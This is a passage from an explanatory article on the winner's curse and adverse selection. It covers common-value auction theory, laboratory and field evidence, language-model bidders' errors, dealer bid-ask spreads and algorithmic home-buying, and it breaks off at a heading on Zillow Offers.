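In the uniform model, the bidder with the lowest estimate drops out when the price reaches that estimate. Suppose this happens at 34, and the agent's estimate is 50. The item's value must be within 12 of both estimates, so it lies between 38 and 46. If the agent has the highest estimate, every value in that range is equally likely, and the agent should stay in until the price reaches the midpoint, 42. If the first bidder had dropped out at 44, the range would be 38 to 56 and the limit would be 47. Later departures add no information in this model, because estimates between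 the lowest and the highest are equally likely under every value that remains possible.

A bidder can therefore correct an overestimate before it commits to a price. But a careful bidder earns less, because its rivals also know more and bid closer to the true value. The table shows the winner's expected profit in equilibrium when ε = 12.

| Auction | Four bidders | Seven bidders |
|---|---|---|
| First-price | 4.8 | 3.0 |
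| Second-price | 3.6 | 2.6 |
| Open ascending | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With only two bidders, an ascending auction has no such advantage over a second-price auction, because it ends as soon as one of them drops out. The same is true if the auction site hides who is still bidding. The agent can then infer from a rising price that at least one rival remains, but not how many have left or when.

### Private values and mixtures

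With private values, bidders don't need to correct for what winning reveals. In a first-price auction they still bid below their value to make a profit, but in a second-price auction they bid their full value. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020) explains that, in a second-price auction, bidding less risks losing a profitable purchase and bidding more risks winning at a loss. Private values also seem to be easier for language models. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, the reasoning model GPT-5-mini's first-price bids were almost exactly at equilibrium with private values but about 30% away from it with common values.

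When an item has both private and common value, the agent should correct only its estimate of the common part. The correction is smaller than in a purely common-value auction, because a bidder may win through a private advantage rather than an overestimate.

Suppose four dealers each estimate a lot's resale price with a standard error of $1,000, and each bases its bid on that estimate minus its own repair costs, which it knows. If all four have the same costs, the winner overestimates the resale price by about $1,030 on average. If costs vary independently between dealers with a standard deviation of $1,000, the average overestimate falls to about $730, and with a standard deviation of $2,000, to about $460.

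These are averages over all winners. A dealer with unusually low costs should correct by less, since its costs help explain why it won, while one with high costs should correct by more, because it probably needed a large overestimate to win.

### An unknown number of bidders

An agent often doesn't know how many rivals it has. This is a minor complication when values are private, because the equilibrium bid is then a weighted average of the equilibrium bids for each possible number of rivals (Lauermann and Speit, 2023, *Bidding in Common-Value Auctions with an Unknown Number of Competitors*).

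With common values, winning is also evidence about how many rivals there were. Suppose the agent in the uniform model thinks it is equally likely to face three rivals or six. A given estimate is the highest of four a quarter of the time and the highest of seven a seventh of the time, so winning shifts the odds to 7 to 4 in favour of the smaller auction. The expected value given a win is 42.8 with three rivals and 41 with six. Weighting these by the new odds gives 42.1, slightly above their simple average of 41.9.

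The effect can be much larger when the number varies more. In an example from Lauermann and Speit, an item is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the number of rivals is random. Say it averages nine. Leaving aside what the winner's own estimate implies, the item's expected value given a win depends on where that estimate lies in the range of possible estimates:

- At the very bottom, it is 0.50. The bidder can win only if no rival turned up, which says nothing about the item.
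- In the middle, it is about 0.25. There were probably several rivals, all with lower estimates.
- At the very top, it is 0.50 again. The bidder always wins, so winning is not evidence of anything.

This breaks the usual assumption that bidders with higher estimates bid more. Lauermann and Speit prove that no equilibrium with this pattern exists when the expected number of rivals is large enough. In their example, one exists with an average of five rivals but not with nine. Instead, bidders with different estimates submit the same bid, because a bidder is more likely to win a tie when few others are in it, which makes winning a weaker sign that the bidder overestimated the item's value.

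The proof does not cover the uniform model, where a bid of x − ε is the best reply whether the agent faces one rival or many. So the agent's designer needs to know how the errors behave before deciding how much the uncertainty matters.

Bidders can lose money by underestimating the number of rivals. Kagel and Levin describe a study by Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau of early auctions for US offshore oil leases, in which winners lost money on average when there were seven or more bidders. Most tracts attracted fewer than six bids. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau favor the explanation that companies adjusted their bids for the number of rivals they expected, and so bid too much for the tracts that drew more.

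The number of bidders can also depend on the item's quality. *A Common Value Auction with Bidder Solicitation* considers a seller who knows what the item is worth and decides how many bidders to invite, without telling them the number. If sellers invite more bidders when the item is poor, an invitation is evidence of low quality even before the agent makes its own estimate.

### A better-informed rival

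The formulas so far assume that all bidders are equally well informed. A better-informed rival will outbid the agent for good items and leave it the bad ones. *Competitive Bidding and Proprietary Information* analyses an auction in which one bidder knows more than the others, and finds that the others earn nothing on average in equilibrium.

For example, an item in a first-price auction is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100. One rival knows its value exactly, and the agent has no information of its own. In equilibrium, the rival bids half the value, and the agent picks a bid at random between 0 and 50. If the agent bids 30, it wins only items worth less than 60, which are worth 30 on average, so it breaks even on average, as it would with any other bid between 0 and 50.

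The agent has to randomise because the rival could exploit a predictable bid. If the agent always bid 30, the rival would bid just over 30 for any item worth more than that, and the agent would win only items worth 15 on average.

An agent can earn a profit if it has some private information, even if a rival knows more. In Kagel and Levin's model, one insider knows the item's value, and each of the other bidders has an estimate that the insider can't see. Those bidders earn a profit in equilibrium, but they must correct their estimates downward by more than they would in an auction with the same total number of equally informed bidders. With four bidders including the insider, an estimate of 50 and ε = 12, the break-even bid is somewhat below 42.8.

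Online display advertising has many auctions of this kind. Websites sell each impression, a single showing of an advertisement to one user, in a separate automated auction. *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising* (Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom, 2016) distinguishes two types of buyer. Performance advertisers want an immediate click or sale and can learn from past results what an impression is worth. Brand advertisers want people to remember a product and can rarely tell which impressions worked.

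In their model, an impression's value to an advertiser is its quality, which is the same for every advertiser, multiplied by how well it matches that advertiser. The performance advertisers know this value for each impression, but the brand advertiser knows only its average. In a second-price auction, any fixed bid by the brand advertiser therefore wins more often when quality is low.

Suppose half the impressions are worth 1 cent to the brand advertiser and half are worth 3 cents. The highest bid from a performance advertiser is always 20% above the brand advertiser's value, so it is 1.2 or 3.6 cents. If an agent bids 2 cents for the brand advertiser, the correct average value, it wins only the 1-cent impressions and loses 0.2 cents on each. If it bid enough to win every impression, it would lose even more, paying an average of 2.4 cents for impressions worth an average of 2 cents, so in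 this case it should not bid at all.

In less extreme cases a profitable bid may exist, but an accurate average value is not enough to find it. Arnosti and colleagues note that the brand advertiser also has to know how the highest performance bid varies and how closely that bid is related to the advertiser's own value, both of which may be hard to learn.

One proposed change to the auction is a modified second bid auction, in which the highest performance bidder wins only if its bid is more than a fixed multiple of the second-highest performance bid, and pays that multiple of the second-highest bid. Otherwise the impression can go to the brand advertiser at a price agreed in advance. An impression's overall quality raises both performance bids by the same proportion, so it doesn't change their ratio. The brand advertiser therefore gets a representative mix of impressions.

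Arnosti and colleagues compare this design with an ideal allocation by someone who can observe quality directly. If match values follow a power law, in which a few matches are far more valuable than the rest, the design achieves at least 94.8% of the ideal value with a well-chosen multiple. An ordinary second-price auction can fall to about half of the ideal value, even with the best minimum price.

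The result holds only if performance advertisers' match values are unrelated. If two shops sell similar shoes to the same user, they may both bid high, and the auction can miss a good match because neither bid stands out. Milgrom and Beck had a commercial interest in the design, which they co-invented. They were paid advisers to OpenX, an advertising company that applied for a patent based on it.

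A buyer's agent usually can't choose the auction rules, and it may face this kind of selection even when no rival knows more about quality. Arnosti and colleagues describe one advertiser that offers $1 a click to reach university students and another that offers $1.25 a click to reach only those studying science, technology, engineering or mathematics. If users are equally likely to click on either advertisement, the second advertiser wins all of the students it bids for. If the first advertiser's agent values clicks using an average over all students, it wrongly includes the students that the second advertiser wins.

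## How people and language models bid when the value is uncertain

A bidder can avoid the winner's curse by working out what an item is likely to be worth, assuming their bid wins, but many people don't. In 1971 three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, argued that oil companies had made this mistake when bidding for US offshore leases. Each company relied on its own estimate of the oil in a tract, won mostly where that estimate was too high, and so earned unexpectedly low returns year after year.

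At the 1969 sale of leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, so the winners could have bid about $530 million less in total and still won. The gap shows how much the companies' bids differed, but whether the winners lost money depends on how much oil they found.

Many economists doubted the engineers' claim because it implied that experienced companies kept repeating an expensive mistake, as Kagel (2003) recounts in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse: Lessons from the Economics Laboratory*. Oil companies also had a motive to complain about overbidding, since their rivals might respond by bidding less. Researchers have since reported the winner's curse in auctions for book rights, baseball players, companies and real estate, but records of real auctions rarely rule out other explanations. For example, the oil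 companies' losses on tracts with seven or more bidders could mean that they ignored what winning implied about a tract's value, or that they expected fewer rivals.

Hendricks and Porter (1988) studied offshore tracts next to ones where companies had already found oil or gas. The companies that owned the neighbouring tracts knew more about the geology, and they made large profits on the leases they won. Other bidders roughly broke even. Theory predicts this result when less-informed bidders allow for what their rivals know, so it is evidence that some oil companies bid carefully.

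### Laboratory auctions

In an experiment, the researcher knows the item's value and can calculate what each bidder should have paid. Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) ran the first experiment on the winner's curse, with MBA students at Boston University. The students bid for the value of four jars, which held 800 pennies, 160 nickels, or paper clips that the researchers had assigned a price. Each jar was worth $8.00, but the students didn't know this. Between 4 and 26 people took part in each first-price auction.

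The students' estimates averaged $5.13, more than a third below the jars' value, but the average winning bid was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. A few very high bids raised the average winning bid considerably. The students also got no feedback between auctions, so the experiment couldn't show whether the curse would persist with practice.

Kagel and Levin ran auctions using the uniform model, in which every estimate falls within a known distance ε of the item's value. Bidders started with a cash balance, kept their profits, and had to leave if losses used up the balance. After each auction they saw everyone's bids and estimates, the item's true value and the winner's profit. They could avoid any risk of loss by bidding ε below their estimate.

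The table shows the winner's average profit in first-price auctions. The equilibrium figures are what the winners would have earned if everyone had bid according to theory. The value of ε differs between rows, so each result is best compared with the equilibrium figure beside it.

| Bidders | Average profit | Equilibrium profit |
|---|---|---|
| No experience, first nine auctions | −$2.57 | $1.90 |
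| At least one earlier experiment, groups of 3–4 | $4.32 | $7.48 |
| At least one earlier experiment, groups of 6–7 | −$0.54 | $4.82 |
| Very experienced, groups of 4, ε = $18 | $3.37 | $6.77 |
| Very experienced, groups of 7, ε = $18 | $0.76 | $3.86 |

The beginners often overbid. About 59% of all their bids, and 82% of the highest bids, were more than the item would be worth on average if the bidder's estimate was the highest. The winner made a profit in only 17% of the auctions, and about 41% of the participants went bankrupt.

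The second and third rows come from Kagel and Levin's 1986 study and describe largely the same people in groups of different sizes. These bidders had learned to bid profitably against two or three rivals without learning why their bids worked. The $0.54 loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero, but their behaviour clearly changed. They bid more in the larger groups, when they should have bid slightly less, and the share of winning bids above the item's expected value given the highest estimate rose from 19% to 54%.

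When the auctioneer announced the lowest estimate, the seller's revenue rose in the small groups but fell in the large ones. In theory, it should rise in both, because bidders who know more compete more closely. The rise in the small groups was only 38% of the predicted amount. In the large groups, revenue fell by $1.79 per auction instead of rising by the predicted $1.78, apparently because the most optimistic bidders realized from the low estimate that they were about to overpay.

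### Could the overbidding have been rational?

Hansen and Lott (1991) objected that the participants could not lose more than their cash balance. Someone with $5 left might sensibly make a very risky bid, since they could gain a lot but lose only $5.

Kagel and Levin replied with simulations for ε = $30, in which a balance of $4.50 was enough to make overbidding unprofitable. Of the 50 bidders, 48 always had at least that much. If the objection were right, bids would also be more reckless in small groups, where a reckless bidder is more likely to win at a profit, but in the experiments they were more reckless in large groups.

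Two later experiments tested the objection. Lind and Plott (1991) let participants earn a steady income from private-value auctions at the same time, which nearly eliminated bankruptcies, but the winner's curse remained. Cox, Dinkin and Smith gave bidders a new balance before every auction, large enough to cover very high bids. This made no significant difference to how people bid across all levels of experience.

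Another possibility is that people enjoy winning and are willing to pay for it. Holt and Sherman (1994) tested this with a version of the takeover problem in which the company is worth 50% more to the buyer than to the owner. If the owner's value is equally likely to be anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, the relevant comparison is between the best offer and the offer of a buyer who ignores what the owner's acceptance implies about the company's value.

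| Owner's value | Best offer | Offer that ignores what acceptance reveals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 50 | 20 | 27.50 |
| 10 to 30 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 to 24 | 20 | 17.75 |

The best offer is twice the minimum in all three cases. A buyer who ignores what acceptance of the offer implies about the company's value will value it at the average for the whole range, and so will offer too much when the maximum is high and too little when it is low. By changing the range, Holt and Sherman got people to make both errors. Enjoyment of winning can't explain this, because it would lead people to offer too much every time.

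### What experience teaches

Experienced bidders earn more partly because the worst bidders have gone bankrupt and left, so their average profits exaggerate how much any one person learned. Kagel, Levin and colleagues (1989), in *First-Price Common Value Auctions*, found that average profits turned positive after bidders had gained experience and the worst had left. Profits were still far below equilibrium, and a sizable minority of bids still exceeded the item's expected value given that the bidder's estimate was the highest.

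Even very experienced bidders in groups of seven earned only about a fifth of the equilibrium profit. In second-price auctions, people did not lower their bids when they faced more rivals, although in theory they should have.

Professional experience didn't help either. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) had construction company managers compete in a laboratory to supply an item of unknown cost, with the lowest bid winning. The managers did no better than students. *Cursed Rationalizability* suggests that they relied on rules of thumb at work and failed to apply them in an unfamiliar setting. Dyer and colleagues expected the curse to be strongest in new markets and in those where bidders come and go too quickly to learn from their losses.

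The auction format can reduce inexperienced bidders' losses. Levin, Kagel and Richard (1996) compared first-price auctions with open ascending ones. Among beginners in groups of seven with ε = $12, the winner lost an average of $3.75 in the first-price auctions and $1.80 in the ascending ones.

The bidders combined their own estimate with the most recent drop-out price, and gave their estimate less weight as more rivals left. The equilibrium rule is to average their estimate with the first drop-out price. The two rules lead to similar prices, but the bidders' rule is easy to follow without understanding that winning is bad news about the item.

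### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005) proposed cursed equilibrium as a model of the mistake. A fully cursed bidder knows how often rivals make each possible bid and what its own estimate implies about the item's value. But it treats the rivals' bids as unrelated to what they know, so it infers nothing about that value from outbidding them.

*Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (Chen, Eden and Wang, 2021) illustrates this with the wallet game. Alice and Bob each have a wallet holding between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and each can see only their own money. They bid against each other in a second-price auction for the money in both wallets. Alice has $30. Bob's wallet holds $50 on average, so a fully cursed Alice bids $80.

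If Bob follows the same rule, Alice wins only when his wallet holds less than $30. When she wins, his wallet holds $15 on average, so the two wallets together are worth $45. She pays Bob's bid, which averages $65, and loses $20 on average. In the usual equilibrium, each player bids twice the amount in their own wallet. Alice then bids $60 and, when she wins, pays $30 and makes $15 on average.

Many people make only part of the correction, so the model has a parameter χ (chi), which runs from 0 for a bidder who makes the full correction to 1 for one who makes none. The bidder's perceived payoff is χ times the payoff they would expect if rivals' bids were unrelated to their information, plus 1 − χ times the correct expected payoff.

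| χ for both players | Alice's bid with $30 | Her average profit when she wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $60 | $15.00 |
| 0.5 | $70 | −$2.50 |
| 1 | $80 | −$20.00 |

The same mistake can make a bid too low. If Alice has $70, she should bid $140, but a fully cursed Alice bids only $120. She assumes that Bob's wallet holds $50 in the close cases that decide the auction, when it holds about as much as hers.

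Partial cursedness can explain a puzzle that Lind and Plott noticed in their experiments. Bidders lost money, even though their bids were closer to equilibrium than to the bids of someone who completely ignores what winning reveals about the item's value. In the wallet game, Alice still loses money when her mistake is halved.

### Other explanations for the mistake

Cursed equilibrium assumes that bidders know how their rivals behave. Bidders could learn this from long experience, but they should then also learn that winning loses money. *Cursed Rationalizability* does not require experience. It starts with every possible bid and repeatedly rules out those that a cursed bidder could not justify by any belief about the rivals' remaining bids. It therefore allows for the mistake in a bidder's first auction, where the experimental evidence for it is strongest.

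Level-k models attribute the same overbidding to limited reasoning about rivals. A level-1 bidder usually assumes rivals bid at random, so it infers nothing about the item's value from winning. A level-2 bidder assumes its rivals are at level 1 and draws the correct conclusions from their bids. A cursed bidder can think as carefully about its rivals' motives and still fail to draw those conclusions.

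*Cursed Rationalizability* gives an example where the two models differ. A company is deciding whether to enter a market that has a 75% chance of being good. A competitor knows whether the market is good and will enter only if it is. The company earns 1 if both enter. If it enters alone, it loses 1 in a good market and 5 in a bad one.

The competitor stays out only when the market is bad, so the expected profit from entering is 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 5 = −0.5. A cursed company also expects the competitor to stay out a quarter of the time, but doesn't connect this with a bad market. It thinks entering alone would lose 2 on average (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 5), so it calculates an expected profit of 0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0.25 and enters. A level-2 company stays out.

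Other experiments suggest that the difficulty isn't mainly about understanding other people. Charness and Levin (2009) turned the takeover problem into a choice that involved no human seller, and people still made the mistake. In a 2025 experiment by Nagel and colleagues, participants bid against computers that copied the participants' own past behaviour. The results were evidence against a literal reading of cursed equilibrium, in which bidders hold false beliefs about how rivals choose their bids.

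These results support an explanation called a failure of contingent thinking, in which people know the rules but don't consider what would have to be true for their bid to win. If this is right, more information about rivals won't be enough to correct the mistake. A bidding program that calculates the item's value given that its bid wins would address the mistake directly.

Ngangoué and Schotter (2022) found a result that none of these theories explains easily. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Causes Overbidding in Auctions?* describes how they compared two auctions for a prize that might pay nothing. Bidders in one auction knew the chance of a payout but had to estimate its size, while bidders in the other knew the size but had to estimate the chance. The two auctions call for the same strategic reasoning, so a bidder who ignores what winning reveals should overbid in both.

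The 55 people in the first auction consistently overbid, while the 52 in the second bid close to equilibrium. When the researchers removed the competition and asked people what they would pay, the answers were similar for both kinds of prize. After later experiments, they concluded that competition itself raises people's valuations when the size of the payout is uncertain. If so, people overbid partly because their estimates are already too high, and not only because they fail to allow for what winning implies.

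### Auctions between language models

In *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran second-price, common-value auctions between two to six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 models. As the number of bidders rose, the median winner's profit fell and winners lost money more often.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, a September 2026 version of the paper, adds first-price auctions and other models. The table shows its results for GPT-4o.

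| Bidders | First-price: average profit | Winners in profit | Second-price: average profit | Winners in profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | 1.30 | 58% |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | 0.07 | 46% |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 | 18% |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 | 12% |

Shah and colleagues compare these results with human losses of $1.68 in groups of four and $3.68 in groups of seven, which they attribute to Kagel and Levin's 1986 study. But that study's original table lists the $4.32 profit and $0.54 loss given above, for people with some experience. The figures Shah and colleagues quote are closer to those for beginners in Levin, Kagel and Richard's experiments, who lost $1.32 to $2.13 in groups of four and about $3.80 in groups of seven when ε was $6 or $12.

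GPT-4o bid below its estimates, but not by enough. Each estimate had an error of up to 20 in either direction, so the highest estimate was too high by 12 on average with four bidders and by 15 with seven. If the bidder with the highest estimate usually won, the winning bid was about 9.5 below that estimate in both cases. GPT-4o seems to have lowered its bids by about the same amount regardless of how many rivals it faced.

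### A second explanation for GPT-4o's losses

The winner's curse may not be the main cause of the losses. According to the 2026 version, the item's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 20 to 29, and the printed instructions for the second-price auctions give bidders this range. A bidder with an estimate of 45 can therefore rule out any value above 29. If the range applies to the table, the average winning bid in first-price auctions with seven bidders was about 30, more than the item could be worth.

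A bidder that used the range but ignored what winning reveals would lose far less than GPT-4o, on average about 0.6 with four bidders and 0.9 with seven, even if it left no margin for profit. Most of GPT-4o's loss would then come from ignoring the range, which was in its instructions. The loss from ignoring the range also grows with the number of bidders, because the highest estimate is further outside it, so the pattern in the table is consistent with either error.

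Shah and colleagues do not restate the range of values beside the profits, and their 2025 version used values from 20 to 79. The spread of the profits fits the narrower range better, unless the errors were smaller than stated. With four bidders, the first-price profits had a standard deviation of 3.87. If values had run from 20 to 79 with errors of up to 20, and higher estimates had led to higher bids, the uncertainty left after seeing the highest estimate would have made the standard deviation nearly 6 or more.

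The two errors need different remedies. A program could reject any bid above the known maximum without using auction theory. That limit wouldn't help a bidder whose estimates are all plausible but who ignores that winning suggests their estimate was too high.

### Results for other models

The 2026 version also tests Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3 8B and GPT-5-mini. Newer models have since replaced all of these and GPT-4o. Every model deviated more from its benchmark in first-price common-value auctions than in second-price ones, as people do.

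GPT-5-mini is the only one of these models that reasons at length before answering. With common values, its deviation was 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule, compared with 60% and 41% for GPT-4o.

These common-value percentages are based on profits, so they aren't comparable with GPT-5-mini's near-zero deviation with private values, which is the difference between its bids and the equilibrium bid. The first-price equilibrium formula that Shah and colleagues use also holds only for estimates at least 20 away from both ends of the value range, and a range of 20 to 29 has no such estimates.

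The figures also vary considerably between runs. GPT-4o deviated by 60% with the randomness of its answers set to medium, 39% at a lower setting and 43% at a higher one. GPT-5-mini may well bid better than GPT-4o in common-value auctions, but 30 auctions and an unsuitable benchmark are weak evidence of how much better.

Models also don't necessarily err in the same direction as people. In second-price auctions with private values, 92% of people's incorrect bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. A company therefore can't assume that a model that loses money in common-value auctions simply has a general tendency to bid too high.

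### Learning from results, and newer tests

GPT-4o didn't improve with practice in private-value auctions. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds in a row, with a record of its earlier bids and profits. In first-price auctions its average deviation was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, tested ChatGPT and DeepSeek in common-value auctions against simulated human bidders and bidders that followed the equilibrium rule. Both models shaded their bids, but not enough to avoid the winner's curse when their estimates were high. Telling them the results of earlier auctions made the curse less severe.

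The two results are compatible. A winner that overbids in a first-price private-value auction still makes a profit if its bid is below its own value, so the mistake isn't obvious from the record. In a common-value auction, the same kind of mistake shows up as a loss. The models also differed, so the type of auction may not fully explain the different results.

*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also warns that the equilibrium bid may not be the best reply to language models that bid aggressively. In the uniform model, bidding ε below the estimate remains best even if every rival shades by a smaller fixed amount. But ChatGPT and DeepSeek did not shade by a fixed amount, since they overbid mainly at high estimates. An agent competing against such models may therefore earn more by estimating how they actually bid.

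*Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) tested a simpler part of the task. It asked small reasoning models, including Qwen3-8B, to choose from a list of possible bids, using data from eBay and the AuctionNet benchmark. When the models' reasoning was limited in length and winners paid their own bids, the models' choices earned 7% to 17% less profit than a calculator's bids would have.

Some of that loss came from models choosing a different option after correctly identifying the best one. This happened in 1,074 of 3,519 eBay cases in which a model wrote down the best option's value and ranked it first. The odds of this mistake were about a third as large when the best option was also the highest bid, which suggests that the models were biased towards high bids. The odds were nearly twice as large when the list had seven options.

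This test shows that a model can calculate correctly in its reasoning and still submit an incorrect bid. It would therefore be safer for the laptop refurbisher to have the language model estimate a lot's resale value and let ordinary code calculate and submit the bid. The test doesn't measure whether a model accounts for what winning reveals about an item's value.

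## Setting prices when the other side decides whether to trade

An agent that makes an offer outside an auction has no rival bids to show that its estimate was too high, but it can learn from the other side's answer. *Try to Avoid the Winner's Curse When Negotiating*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, explains that a seller's acceptance can be bad news about what the buyer has bought.

### The takeover problem

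*The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (Samuelson and Bazerman, 1984) studies an extreme case of the takeover problem described earlier, in which only the owner knows what the company is worth. The company's value to the owner is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and it is worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner accepts any offer that at least matches the company's value to the owner.

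The owner accepts an offer of $60 only if the company is worth $60 or less to them. Companies in that range are worth $30 to their owners on average and $45 to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of $15 when the offer is accepted. A buyer who doesn't account for this might expect a $60 offer to benefit both sides, because the average across all companies is $50 to the owner and $75 to the buyer.

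Other offers fail in the same way. If the owner accepts an offer of b, the company is worth b/2 to them on average, so the buyer's average profit is

1.5 × b/2 − b = −b/4

This holds for any offer up to $100. A buyer who offers more always gets the company but pays more than $100 for something worth $75 on average. The best offer is therefore zero, even though the company is always worth more to the buyer than to the owner. If it were worth k times as much to the buyer, the average profit on an accepted offer would be b(k/2 − 1), so the buyer could make money on average only if k were greater than 2.

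A general rule for pricing an offer follows from the same reasoning. The agent should choose the b that maximises

P(owner accepts b) × (E[value | owner accepts b] − b)

Suppose a third of the laptop lots that fit a description are worth $8,000 to the refurbisher, a third $10,000, and a third $12,000. The agent can't tell them apart, but the owners can, and each will sell for $1,000 less than the lot is worth to the refurbisher.

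| Offer | Lots it buys | Average value of those lots | Profit per lot bought | Profit per offer made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | The worst third | $8,000 | $1,000 | $333 |
| $9,000 | The worst two thirds | $9,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $11,000 | All | $10,000 | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

A buyer who offers $9,000 only breaks even, although that price is $1,000 below the average value of all lots. With the most profitable offer, the buyer gets only the worst lots.

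The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970, using the market for used cars. When owners of good cars refuse a price based on average quality, the average quality of the cars still on sale falls, so buyers offer less and more owners withdraw. In his numerical example, as in the takeover problem, the goods are worth 50% more to buyers than to sellers. If buyers in the takeover problem start by offering $75, the companies they can get are worth $56.25 to them on average. If they then offer $56.25, that average falls to about $42. Each offer is three quarters of the previous one, and eventually nothing sells.

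### Quoting two prices

A dealer who posts both a bid and an ask faces this problem with both prices. *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed how to find the prices at which such a dealer breaks even.

Suppose a share is worth either $100 or $110, with equal probability. Of the traders who approach the dealer, 20% know the share's value. They buy if it is $110 and sell if it is $100. The other 80% trade for unrelated reasons and are equally likely to buy or sell.

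If the share is worth $110, the next trader buys with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If it is worth $100, only uninformed traders buy, so the probability is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The two values were equally likely to begin with, so a purchase means there is a 60% chance that the share is worth $110. The break-even ask is

0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $100 = $106

By the same calculation, a sale means there is a 60% chance that the share is worth $100, so the break-even bid is $104.

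Out of 100 traders, 50 buy on average. Ten of these are informed, and the dealer loses $4 to each. The other 40 each pay $1 more than the share's average value of $105. The dealer gains $40 and loses $40, so the $2 spread yields no profit. Glosten and Milgrom prove that a spread arises even if the dealer doesn't mind risk and expects no profit.

In this example, the spread is $10 multiplied by the informed share of traders.

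| Informed share | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $105.00 | $105.00 |
| 20% | $104.00 | $106.00 |
| 50% | $102.50 | $107.50 |
| 100% | $100.00 | $110.00 |

*Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an older account of this trade-off, in which a wider spread reduces the dealer's losses to informed traders and increases its gains from the rest. That is true only while uninformed traders keep trading. Suppose half of them will pay up to $1.50 to trade immediately and the other half up to $2.50. When 20% of traders are informed, trading costs $1 and everyone stays. When 40% are informed, it costs $2 and the $1.50 group leaves. Of every 100 traders, 70 then remain, 40 of them informed, so the cost rises to $2.86 and the other uninformed traders leave too. The market closes, much as it does in Akerlof's model.

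### Stale quotes

A dealer also has to change its prices after each trade. Once someone has bought at $106, the chance that the share is worth $110 is 60%, and repeating the calculation gives a new bid of $105 and a new ask of about $106.92. An agent that leaves its ask at $106 loses 92 cents on average to the next buyer. If its ask is still $106 after three purchases, it loses about $2.35 on average to the fourth buyer. Markouts, which compare each trade with the market price a fixed time later, can reveal these losses.

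Public news makes the problem worse because traders can profit just by being faster than the agent. If the company announces results that make its shares worth $110, anyone who reads the announcement before the agent raises its ask can buy at $106. Traders call this picking off a stale quote. If the agent uses a language model that takes a minute to interpret the announcement, its old price stays open for that minute, so it needs a simpler program that can withdraw its quotes at once.

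### Why anyone trades

The uninformed traders in Glosten and Milgrom's model lose money on average, so they need some other reason to trade. Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem (1982) covers the case where nobody has one. Suppose no trade would benefit both sides given the traders' initial holdings, the traders agree on how to interpret evidence, and they then receive private information. If it is common knowledge that they are all rational and willing to make a trade, none of them can expect to gain from it. Common knowledge means that everyone knows this, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

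Suppose one dealer believes a share is worth $103 and another believes it is worth $107, so both expect to gain from a sale at $105. If they are trading only on information about the share's value, one dealer's gain is the other's loss, and they can't both be right. Each should therefore ask why the other is willing to trade at that price.

Real trade occurs because these assumptions fail. A homeowner may need to move quickly, an airline may want protection against rising fuel prices, and the refurbisher has a workshop that makes broken laptops worth more to it than to their owners. People also interpret the same evidence differently or overrate their own judgment. But a real reason to trade isn't always enough. In the takeover problem, the seller's knowledge outweighs the 50% gain.

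Platypus Economics (2026), in *I Championed Prediction Markets. Look What They've Become*, recommends asking why the other side wants to do business with you. An agent's designer can ask this about each type of trade. If the only reason is that the agent's estimate differs from the other side's, the agent needs evidence that its estimates are better.

### Companies that buy houses by algorithm

iBuyers are companies that use automated valuations to make cash offers for houses, often within hours, and then resell them. Their sellers have a good reason to trade, since a listed house takes about 90 days to sell, but they also know things about their houses that an algorithm doesn't.

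*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) examined property records from five US markets between 2013 and 2018. iBuyers' share of sales in Phoenix, Arizona, rose from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018. They resold houses for about 5% more than they paid, before costs. Much of that spread came from paying 3.6% less than other buyers did for houses with the same recorded characteristics, in the same area and at the same time. This discount cost the average seller about $9,000. Sellers also paid service fees at least as high as an estate agent's.

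A simple statistical model based on houses' recorded characteristics explained more than 80% of the price variation in iBuyers' transactions and 68% in other sales. Buchak and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary buyers use information the algorithms miss, such as the view or the condition of the house next door. iBuyers also buy more uniform houses, which could explain part of the difference.

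iBuyers bought no houses in the quarter of the market that was hardest to price, even in areas where they were active. They earned their lowest returns on the harder-to-price houses they did buy. That is what adverse selection would cause, though the sellers needn't have been hiding defects. A homeowner can compare an iBuyer's offer with an agent's valuation and accept only when the offer looks generous. The noisier the algorithm's estimates, the more it overpays in the cases where owners accept.

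Buchak and colleagues also built a model of the housing market and fitted it to these data. If iBuyers could no longer tell good houses from bad ones except by features that a contract can specify, their market share would fall from roughly 5% to just above 1%. But a dealer that had perfect information and was as slow as an ordinary buyer would have a share near 0%, because people sell to iBuyers mainly for speed. Even with perfect technology, dealers would handle at most 20% of sales.

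Slow resale makes adverse selection worse. An empty house costs money to maintain, and a leaking roof can go unnoticed when nobody lives there. A dealer that expects to hold a house for longer has to offer less, which drives away owners of better houses. Very fast markets are also a problem for dealers, because owners can sell quickly without one and those with good houses refuse the discounted offer.

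### Zillow Offers

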